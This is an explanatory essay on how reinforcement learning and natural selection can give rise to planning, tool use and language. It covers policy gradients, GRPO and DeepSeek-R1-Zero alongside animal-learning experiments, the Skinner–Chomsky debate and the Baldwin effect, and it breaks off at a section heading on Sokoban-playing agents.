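# How training by reward or selection gives rise to planning, tool use and language

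## What do reward, selection, planning, tool use and language mean here?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries things, receives a score for how they turn out, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Its trainers decide what counts as success, such as a solved puzzle, a won game or a correct answer, but do not demonstrate how to achieve it. Evolution by natural selection is similar in one respect, since a habit spreads when the animals that have it leave more offspring, without anyone grading the habit itself. Both processes can produce abilities that nobody scored. Game-playing networks that learned only from wins and losses have shown signs of looking ahead, simulated agents have started using objects as tools or settled on signals, and language models rewarded only for final answers have begun to check their own work. How we explain these abilities, and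 how much of them we attribute to reward, depends on what we mean by a few terms that researchers often use loosely.

### Policy, reward and rollout

Suppose an agent (whatever does the acting) is in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. It acts twice, each time either grabbing for the key or pushing the door, and the door opens only if the agent already holds the key when it pushes. The reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to probabilities of its possible actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. If an untrained policy grabs or pushes with equal probability, four rollouts are equally likely: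 grab-grab, grab-push, push-grab and push-push. Only grab-push opens the door, so the average reward is 1/4.

Policy gradient methods raise that average by making actions more probable when they were followed by higher reward than usual, and less probable when the reward fell short. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the family its early name, REINFORCE, and showed that its adjustments lie along the slope of expected reward. In symbols:

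∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward of one rollout, and b is the baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity most steeply, and E for an average over many rollouts. For every action in a rollout, training finds the change in the weights that would make that action more probable, then applies it in proportion to how much better than usual the whole rollout went.

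The formula does not describe the lock. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's course on reinforcement learning, derives this result. The workings of the environment do not depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out when one takes the slope, leaving only the action probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the whole expression can be rewritten as an average that a trainer can estimate by sampling. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction.

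With a baseline of 1/4 in the room example, the rollout grab-push scores 3/4 above the baseline and each of the others scores 1/4 below it. Grabbing at the first move therefore gains 3/4 from grab-push and loses 1/4 from grab-grab, while pushing at the first move loses 1/4 twice. So the agent learns to pick up the key, although picking it up earns no reward itself. The basic reason reward can produce an ability it never targets is that an outcome reward credits every step in a successful rollout, and helpful steps occur more often in successes than in failures. Pointless steps in a successful rollout get credit too, but over many rollouts they get about as much blame.

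The same game shows the mechanism's limits. Suppose the agent grabs the key with probability p and, once it has the key, pushes the door with probability q. The expected reward is pq, so the benefit of grabbing the key more often is proportional to q. If the agent almost never pushes the door after grabbing the key, training barely reinforces grabbing it. Training can then reach a plateau, a long stretch in which measured performance hardly changes.

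### Selection and text prediction

Reward learning changes one agent through its own actions, while selection changes which agents a population contains. Suppose a hundred policies each play the key game many times. The trainer keeps the ten that open the most doors, copies them with small random changes to their weights, and repeats. This procedure scores each policy as a whole and ignores which moves it made and when, so a successful policy passes on all its tendencies, including responses to situations that never arose. Selection therefore discards information that a policy gradient would use, but because it needs no gradient, it can act on anything that varies and is copied, such as an animal's anatomy or the design of a learning rule.

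Training by reward and training by selection overlap. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method that randomly perturbs a policy's weights, scores each perturbed copy on an episode of the task, and combines the scores into an estimate of the slope for a single update. Scoring random variants is a form of selection, but the resulting update is close to a policy gradient. For years researchers assumed that such methods would not work on large language models, until Qiu, Gan and colleagues used one to adjust every weight in models with billions of parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). They wrote that reinforcement learning was still the dominant method.

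Text prediction uses a different kind of score. In pretraining, a language model reads a large body of human writing and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that the human author actually wrote. Suppose the text were records of people playing the key game, and a third of the players rattled the door before looking for the key. A perfect predictor would give door-rattling a probability of one third, and whether the door opened would make no difference to the score. The model would still have learned key-grabbing from the records without any reward. Learning from text is therefore a possible alternative explanation for every later claim that reward taught a language model something.

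Pretraining also uses a fixed collection of text, whereas a policy under reward training generates its own data, which change as the policy changes. As a result, the loss in a policy gradient program can fall while the agent gets worse, unlike in ordinary prediction, where a falling loss indicates improvement. OpenAI therefore tells students to watch only the average reward.

### How language models combine the two

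The terms of reward learning apply fairly easily to language models. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, the choice of the next token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 as an action, and the full response as the rollout. Reward training can then score properties of a whole response, such as whether a proof reaches the right number or a program passes its tests. Word-by-word prediction trains for these properties only indirectly.

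Models are usually trained by imitation first and then by reward, partly because reward training can strengthen only what sometimes succeeds. A model that began with random strings of tokens would take a very long time to produce its first correct solution to an equation. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates a weakness of imitation with an experiment by the computer scientist Stephane Ross, who trained a network to copy his driving in a racing game. Because Ross drove well, the network had few examples of how to recover near the edge of the track. A small error put it in an unfamiliar position, where it made a larger one, and it soon left the road. Errors can compound in the same way in long chains of reasoning. In reward training, the model practises on its own attempts, so its training includes the mistakes it makes.

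*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually simple version of the combination. The company started with a base model, meaning a language model before this reward training, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked human examples. It rewarded the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for placing its reasoning between set markers. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used more stages to train the model it released as R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes alternating rounds of supervised examples and reward, including one round of imitation on about 800,000 samples, many of them the best outputs from the model's own earlier stage.

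### GRPO: from right and wrong to an update

The policy gradient needs a baseline, and getting a good one for a language model takes a lot of compute. The standard method before 2024, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and calculates the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question.

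The procedure runs as follows. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt; DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16. A checker gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which is still how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the advantage of that answer:

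Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or a useless one. The update makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable. Two restraints keep the changes small. A clipping rule ignores further gains once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty grows as the policy departs from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in its 2024 work, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point.

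When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. But when only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is nearly 4, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

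DeepSeek-R1-Zero illustrates the key game's lesson at full scale. Its training rewarded correctness and format, yet its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and increasingly included checks, reconsideration and alternative approaches. These habits made a correct answer more likely, so training strengthened them. But the base model had already been trained on a lot of human writing in which people check their work. The run shows that reward can make such habits common, but it can't by itself show whether reward created a new ability or made an existing one appear more reliably, which is called elicitation.

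### Planning, tool use and language

Claims about these abilities are easy to make from a good video clip, so each needs a definition that an experiment could contradict.

Planning means choosing actions by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. A program can play a game well without planning. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program might keep a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position and always move to the highest-rated position it can reach. After enough games it will set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, though it never looks past its next move, because its estimates already reflect how later moves tend to turn out. One way to test for planning is to change the consequences of an action, say by ruling that one square no longer counts. A planner that takes in the new rule can change its move at once,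 while the program with the table needs many more games. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a neural network is planning, so researchers also look for a plan inside the network and alter it to see whether the actions change to match.

A written plan can also mislead, because a system may not act on it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deliberation over a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. A model's to-do list meets this definition only if it governs what the model does next. In 2023, enthusiasts put GPT-4 in a loop, under the name BabyAGI, and had it write such lists. The lists were sensible, but according to one early review recounted by Understanding AI, the system kept rewriting the first task and did not move on to the second.

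An agent uses a tool when it applies an outside object or program to a task because of what that object or program does. For language models, Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions, which either fetch information or change the environment. A search query is an action. But a model that has merely imitated examples may issue a query wherever the examples had one and then answer as it would have anyway. To test for this, an experimenter can replace the search results with different ones. If the answer never changes, the model isn't using the results. For physical tools, the experimenter can remove the need for the tool and see whether the agent leaves it alone. The agent in the key game is a doubtful case by that standard, because it has only ever encountered a locked door and would very likely grab the key even if the door were open.

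At minimum, language here means communication, in which a sender's signal depends on something the receiver cannot observe and the receiver acts differently because of the signal. Language in the fuller sense also has parts that recombine, so a receiver that has learned "red circle" and "blue square" can act correctly on "red square" the first time it hears it. Two simulated agents may look as if they talk when one emits a different symbol in each situation, even if the other ignores every symbol. In that case, scrambling the signals leaves the receiver's behaviour unchanged. Researchers can test whether parts recombine by withholding some combinations during training, since a code with one unanalysable symbol per message will fail on the new ones. Language models get their language from pretraining, so for them the question is whether reward moves their words and grammar away from human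 usage, a change known as language drift.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

A sharp threshold is a narrow range over which an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete. Reports of sudden abilities can refer to three different graphs, and the meaning of a threshold depends on what the horizontal axis measures.

The horizontal axis may be training time. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero suddenly used the word "wait" more often while reconsidering its work, which the researchers called an "aha moment". Over the same training, the average length of its answers rose steadily. Change within one run can therefore look abrupt or gradual, depending on which quantity is plotted.

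Researchers may instead plot an ability against model size. When they say that reasoning emerges once models are large enough, each point on their graph is a separate model. An ability that small models lack and large ones have may still have grown smoothly while each large model was trained.

The axis may also be a condition of training, such as the mix of tasks, the reward or the length of an attempt. R1-Zero's performance and answer length both jumped at about step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Its researchers attribute the jump to that change, though it looks like a breakthrough on a plot of performance against training time. Thresholds of this kind are also easy to miss. Suppose a trainer runs the same training twenty times with different shares of easy problems, and the hard problems become solvable only when the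 easy ones exceed a tenth of the mix. Each run might improve smoothly or not at all, so someone who watched only one couldn't tell that the threshold existed.

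## What did theories of learning and evolution say reward and selection could do?

The claim that reward can build complicated behaviour is much older than neural networks. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or worked a latch, and he timed their escapes over many trials. The cats clawed and squeezed until something happened to work, and their escape times mostly fell gradually. He drew a general law from results like these, and psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have extended or attacked it ever since.

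### The law of effect

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed the law of effect, which is roughly that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely when discomfort does. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. This is close to a verbal description of a policy gradient, with the strength of the connection between situation and response in place of an action's probability, although Thorndike included no baseline for the usual amount of satisfaction.

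Thorndike denied that needing a solution helps an animal to find one. In his account, a trapped cat acts from instinct and habit, and escape strengthens the response that came just before it. The psychologist Eliot Hearst stresses that the cat acquires only a bond between situation and response, with no expectation of food. Such a cat can't plan, because nothing in it represents what an action would lead to.

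Thorndike thought that this law, together with a law of exercise by which repetition strengthens a response, explained all learning, including reasoning and speech. On his account, a child babbles and the parents reward sounds that resemble words. A child who can make thirty syllables has one chance in thirty of producing the best match for a one-syllable word, but only one in nine hundred for a two-syllable word, which he thought explained why longer words are so much harder. By the same arithmetic, a ten-syllable sentence would have about one chance in 600 trillion, and reward can't strengthen a sentence that the child never produces. Thorndike's solution was that children build on sounds and words they already have.

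Thorndike also recognized that delayed rewards make learning harder. He expected that if a cat could open each of four boxes by turning a button, but the boxes opened after delays of 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds, it would learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never learn the last.

### Sudden solutions, and learning without reward

A cat in a puzzle box often couldn't see how the latch worked, so it could do little except try things. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Kohler (1925) reported experiments on chimpanzees in Tenerife, most of them from 1914, in which the animal could see everything it needed. He blocked the direct way to a piece of fruit and left a roundabout way open.

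A chimpanzee named Sultan had two hollow bamboo rods, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars, and one thin enough to fit inside the other. He failed to get the banana for over an hour, during which he fetched a box that didn't help and pushed one rod along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit. Kohler put a finger in the open end of a rod as a hint, but this had no effect and he gave up. According to the keeper, within about five minutes Sultan was playing with the rods and happened to hold them end to end. He then pushed the thin one into the thick one and ran to the bars to pull in a banana. The next day he joined the rods after trying the old method for a few seconds. Later he joined three rods, and he once put down a rod without trying it because both its ends were closed.

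Kohler argued that if success merely strengthens chance movements, a first solution should look like a lucky string of fragments amid a lot of irrelevant activity. Instead, he often saw a chimpanzee pause, look around, and then carry out one smooth run of actions that fitted the whole layout. He took that as the mark of insight. He admitted that an accident had helped one chimpanzee, Sultan, but thought what mattered was how Sultan then used it. Box stacking was less impressive. A chimpanzee could suddenly get the idea of putting one box on top of another, but got the boxes to stay up only by muddling around.

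Sultan had also handled sticks for a long time, and Kohler could not isolate the effect of that experience. In *"Insight" in the Pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) rewarded pigeons for pushing a box towards a target on the floor and, separately, for climbing on a box and pecking a toy banana. When the birds first met a banana out of reach and a box standing elsewhere, they looked back and forth, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had not learned to push towards a target failed. A sudden first solution is therefore compatible with the animal having learned its parts through reward, and we can infer little from its suddenness about whether the animal planned.

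In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, another group never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. The third group made many errors before food appeared, but almost as soon as it did, they ran the maze about as well as the rats that had always been fed there. They had evidently learned the layout earlier, and food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. A pure policy gradient could not produce it, because ten days of zero reward, compared with a usual reward of zero, would give no update.

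Defenders of reward answered that exploration might satisfy a drive of its own, and that errors had fallen slightly even before the food arrived. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected that a curiosity drive explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that learning took place. He also cited monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. This may be evidence that learning does not need reward, or that rewards include more than food and water.

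Tolman wrote in 1948 that rats form something like a map of their surroundings. Philosophers and psychologists often treat this as his break with behaviourism, which explained behaviour through observable stimuli and responses. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that this reading projects later psychology onto him. Whatever Tolman meant, the experiment shows that reward can lead rats to use what they had already learned without it.

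### How experiments separate habits from goals

The standard way to tell whether an animal is acting from habit or from knowledge of consequences is to change the value of an outcome while the animal is away from the task. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that had no reason to dislike the pellets. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now brought something nasty. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

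Long practice can remove the effect. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats with 500 kept pressing. Kohler had noticed something similar in Sultan. After weeks of work with boxes, Sultan sometimes dragged one to the bars even though the fruit lay on the ground outside, where a box could not help him reach it.

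Psychologists call the first kind of control goal-directed and the second habitual. *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) matched goal-directed control to model-based reinforcement learning and habitual control to model-free. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out an action's value when needed, while a model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out. Planning, in the sense used here, requires knowledge of what leads to what, whereas the noughts-and-crosses program that consults its table of positions is model-free.

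Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, devised a test that distinguishes model-free from model-based learning in people without making them ill. For example, a person might choose between two buttons. Button A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and otherwise to a blue one, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers further choices that may pay money. If the person presses A, gets the less likely blue screen and wins, a model-free learner would now favour A, because pressing A was followed by a win. A model-based learner would favour B, because blue has just paid and B is more likely to lead to it. People's choices showed a mixture of both.

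*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a model-free learner can imitate the model-based pattern on this test if it treats recent events as part of its situation. For example, it can learn the rule "after a win on blue, press B", which earns plenty of reward without any calculation about where B leads. With enough practice on one task, a learner acting from habit can appear to plan, so tests of planning need changes that the learner has not practised.

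### Skinner and Chomsky on language

B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) was the most ambitious attempt to explain language by reward. The book was an interpretation of everyday speech, not a report of experiments. Skinner used concepts from his work on animals, above all reinforcement, his term for an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. In the laboratory, a rat pressed a bar and received a pellet. Through a procedure called shaping, an experimenter could also reward closer and closer approximations to a complex act until the animal performed it, even though it would never have done so at first.

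Skinner defined verbal behaviour as behaviour that other people reinforce, and he classified utterances by what controls them. "Pass the salt" is a mand, which a speaker who lacks salt says because saying it has brought salt before. "Fox" is a tact if the presence of a fox evokes it. He treated grammar largely as a set of further responses, called autoclitics, that arrange and qualify the main words.

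Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. Someone looking at a painting may say "Dutch", and Skinner would attribute this to subtle properties of the picture. But the same person might have said "Tilted" or mentioned a camping trip. We can always name a property that controlled the remark, but only after we have heard it. Chomsky also pointed out that he had often said "Eisenhower" when Eisenhower was nowhere near. Skinner used "reinforcement" just as loosely, so that a writer could be reinforced by readers centuries later. The theory covers very little speech unless its terms are used this loosely, and then "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than "X wants Y" or "X likes Y". The law of effect also becomes a tautology, since a reinforcer is by definition whatever strengthens behaviour.

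Chomsky's other main argument concerned sentences that nobody has heard before. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" seem to follow the same pattern, but if we replace "can be", the first takes "are" and the second takes "is". Speakers must therefore grasp some structure that the word order doesn't show. Children acquire this quickly, and an immigrant's child may pick up perfect speech from other children in the street, without careful shaping by adults. Chomsky inferred that people are somehow specially equipped to construct grammars, but he wrote that no evidence yet supported any specific claim about how much came from feedback and how much from the child.

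Skinner never published a detailed answer to Chomsky's review. MacCorquodale (1970), in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, replied that the book offered a hypothesis to be tested, and that Chomsky had directed much of his criticism at a theory Skinner rejected, that reward works by reducing drives. The claim that reward strengthens behavior need not be a tautology, because an experimenter can discover that food strengthens bar-pressing and then predict that it will strengthen another behavior. Thorndike had already avoided the circularity differently, by defining a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to preserve.

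These replies make reinforcement defensible as a scientific idea, but they don't explain how a child comes to understand a new sentence. Evidence about parents made this harder to explain by reinforcement. Brown and Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether what a child said was true, and hardly on whether it was grammatical. Yet Chomsky acknowledged several dozen experiments in which reward did affect speech. For instance, people produced more plural nouns when the experimenter said "good" after each one, usually without noticing. The reward changed how often people used forms they already knew, which is a much weaker effect than teaching them the grammar.

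Language models also complicate Chomsky's position. They learn fluent grammar in pretraining without built-in grammatical rules, though from far more words than any child hears. But they learn it by predicting words rather than through reward, so their success doesn't vindicate Skinner.

### Long sequences without foresight

Shaping needs a patient trainer. Animals in the wild learn long sequences without one, and Thorndike's law seems unable to carry credit back from a late reward to an early step. Part of the answer is conditioned reinforcement: something that has led to food becomes rewarding itself. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The Power of Associative Learning and the Ontogeny of Optimal Behaviour*, turned this old idea into a model with two rules:

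Δv(S→B) = α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B) ]

Δw(S) = α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

Here the animal meets situation S, does B, and ends up in situation S′. The inborn value of S′ is u, which is high for food and zero for a stick. The learned value of S′ is w, and the learned value of doing B in S is v. Δ means the change after one experience, and α is a learning rate, which can differ between the two rules. The higher v is compared with the values of the other actions, the more often the animal chooses B.

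Suppose an ape must pick up a stick, carry it to a tube and poke out food worth 1, with α at 0.5 and all learned values starting at zero. The first success changes values only at the last step. The value of poking rises to 0.5, and so does the value of being at the tube with the stick. On the second success, carrying the stick leads to a situation worth 0.5, so the value of carrying rises to 0.25. On the third, the value of picking up the stick rises to 0.125. Credit moves back one step with each success, and the ape never has to imagine the food. Closely related rules are standard in machine learning.

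This also reduces how much the animal depends on luck. If each of four steps offers ten actions and any mistake sends the animal back to the start, the first success takes about 10,000 attempts. If a mistake only delays the animal, or if it sometimes starts near the end, each step takes about ten tries. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda also include inborn tendencies, which limit the actions an animal tries. They conclude that such learning may account for optimal behaviour, including tool use, in most, and perhaps all, non-human animals.

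Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, applied the model to two well-known experiments. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, let bonobos and orangutans choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, take them to a waiting room, and return an hour later to an apparatus where the right tool would earn a reward. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, had ravens select a tool, or a token to exchange for food, for use up to 17 hours later. In both experiments the animals had already learned that the object led to food. In Lind's simulations this earlier learning gave the object a high value, so the simulated animals chose it over worthless objects without representing the future occasion when they would use it. The results matched the main patterns in the data, and Lind concluded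 that one can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation.

Researchers who believe animals plan have looked for cases where a general liking for tools would not help. In *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and passed over tools that had been useful before. An associative learner could still succeed if it remembered the apparatus and had learned which tool went with it. This explanation is legitimate, but it relies heavily on memory.

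*Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (Raby, Alexis and colleagues, 2007) reports a result that is harder for the model to explain. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they went hungry. When they unexpectedly had a chance to store food one evening, they put more of it in the room where they had gone hungry, although storing food there had never been rewarded. Perhaps remembering hunger in that room simply made them store more food there, but the equations above don't predict this without an extra assumption.

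Lind also pointed to programs that beat people at chess as evidence of what associative learning can do. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the best known of them, AlphaZero, relied on more than learning. It learned to evaluate positions by playing, but it chose moves by searching through future positions with an algorithm its designers had supplied. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks that had no built-in search.

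### How learning can turn a peak into a slope

Selection, like reward, cannot favor a success until one occurs. If an ability requires 20 genes, each with two possible settings, and only one of the 2²⁰ combinations (1,048,576) gives any benefit, an animal with 19 right settings is no better off than one with none. Biologists picture this as a flat plain with a single spike. In a population of 1,000 random individuals, the correct combination would appear about once in a thousand generations, and mating would then tend to break it up.

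Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, let some of the genes leave their setting open. In their simulation each gene started out right with probability one quarter, wrong with probability one quarter, and open with probability one half. During its life an individual made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open settings and stopped if it hit on the correct combination. Its fitness, which determined its chance of becoming a parent, was

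1 + 19n / 1000

where n is the number of trials still left when it succeeded. An individual with even one wrong gene could never succeed, so its fitness stayed at 1.

For individuals with no wrong genes, the formula implies the following averages:

| Open settings | Chance that one guess is right | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
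| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 0 | certain | about 20 |

Fitness now rises gradually as an animal has more of the right genes. An animal with ten right genes and ten open ones has a good chance of finding the answer, and one with twelve right genes finds it sooner and has more offspring. At the start, about three individuals in a thousand have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is about 0.003), which is enough for selection to begin. Within roughly 20 generations, the simulated population had lost almost all its wrong genes.

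Offspring inherited their parents' genes but not what their parents had learned, yet learning still affected which genes spread. Psychologists had proposed this effect in the 1890s, and it is now named after one of them, James Mark Baldwin. Many genes stayed open to the end, because fixing the rest adds little once an animal needs only a few guesses. With four open genes, the average fitness is already 19.7.

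Learning reduced the number of births needed to find the right combination, but not the number of guesses. A thousand individuals with a thousand trials each can make a million guesses in a single generation, about as many as a blind search would need. But an animal uses far fewer resources to make a guess than a population uses to produce another animal. The model also assumes that an animal recognises the right combination when it finds it, and that the right combination never changes. Without the first assumption, animals would have no reason to stop guessing at the right combination, and the fitness slope would disappear.

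### Did language evolve gradually?

Theories of how language evolved also disagree about whether half an ability is useful. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural Language and Natural Selection*, held that grammar is a complex device for conveying meaning through a string of sounds, and that natural selection is the only known process that produces such devices. They expected grammar to have evolved in many small steps. They argued that simplified languages are useful, as young children and speakers of pidgins show, and that small advantages are enough for selection to act on. They cited a calculation that a variant that leaves 1% more offspring can go from 0.1% to 99.9% of a population in about 4,000 generations. They also used Hinton and Nowlan's result to explain how evolution could make innate some parts of a language that its users at first had to learn.

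In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky (2016) argue that language originated suddenly. They reduce the core of syntax to one operation, Merge, which takes two items and forms a set from them. Merge can also apply to the sets it forms, so repeating it builds structures of unlimited depth. They argue that nobody can have half of Merge, so it appeared whole, through some small change in the brain of one individual of our own species. It would first have improved that individual's thinking, and speech came later. This answers the objection that the first speaker would have had nobody to talk to.

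De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, calculated what it would take for a single mutation to have produced human language. A new mutation, even a beneficial one, usually dies out by chance while it is rare. If it raises the number of offspring by 1%, its chance of eventually spreading to everyone is only about 2%. For a 20% advantage the chance is roughly 31%, but mutations that beneficial hardly ever arise. Suppose the average beneficial mutation gives a 1% advantage and larger ones become exponentially rarer. Only about one in 500 million beneficial mutations would then give an advantage of at least 20%, and this rarity far outweighs their better chance of spreading. Given a population of at most about 15,000 and the limited time available, De Boer and colleagues found that the most probable history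 was a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

Their result depends on assumptions about the sizes of mutations, and it doesn't show whether Merge has useful parts. In *All or Nothing* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Berwick and Chomsky insisted that it has none. The calculation does remove one reason for believing in a single mutation, that the short time available favours it. In any case, people's abilities could have changed suddenly even if their genes changed gradually, if the last of many modest mutations completed a system that earlier ones had built for other uses. Experiments with agents that develop signals when rewarded for cooperating can test how much pressure communication itself supplies, but they can't show what happened to our ancestors.

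### Is reward enough?

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) revived Thorndike's ambition on a larger scale. It proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger needs to climb, recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, a simple goal in a rich enough world would require perception, memory, planning and social skill, and in humans, language. The essay's main precedent was AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies in chess and Go although its reward depended only on winning or losing.

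The first part of this is hard to refute because almost any behaviour maximises some reward if one may choose the reward afterwards, which was Chomsky's objection to Skinner. The essay also makes a stronger and more substantive conjecture, that a sufficiently powerful learner trained by reward in a rich environment would in practice develop these abilities. But Silver and his co-authors gave no guarantee about how much experience that would take, and Thorndike's syllables and Hinton and Nowlan's spike both show how fast the amount needed can grow. The squirrel also inherits eyes, limbs and a great deal of instinct from evolution before it starts learning from reward.

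Other critics doubt that a single number can express every goal. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that agents with several conflicting aims should keep them separate, since adding them into one score fixes the trade-off in advance and hides it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose we want an agent always to turn left or always to turn right, and never to mix the two. If both policies are to earn the most reward possible, left and right must each be a best action in every situation, so an agent that alternates scores just as well. Designers can fix this case by including the agent's first turn in the situation, so the proof limits how they can write rewards more than it limits what reward could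 teach. Precup and Singh, who helped to write *Reward Is Enough*, also helped to write this paper.

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which focuses more on engineering. They argue that systems trained on human text will run short of good new data and inherit human mistakes, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own action. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. People would guide which measurements counted, and the system would adjust its reward when they were dissatisfied. This is a partial concession to the critics, because people would have to keep judging what to reward.

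One of their leading examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This illustrates how far reward can take a system once it sometimes succeeds. Because AlphaProof started from human proofs, the example doesn't show whether reward would have been enough without them.

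## Can a game-playing network learn to plan from reward alone?

AlphaZero chose its moves with a search algorithm that its designers supplied, so we can't infer from its success whether reward alone leads a network to plan. To test this, researchers need a network with no built-in search or model of the game, and a game that is hard to win without looking ahead. Most have used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall may make the level impossible to finish.

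### An agent that does better when it waits

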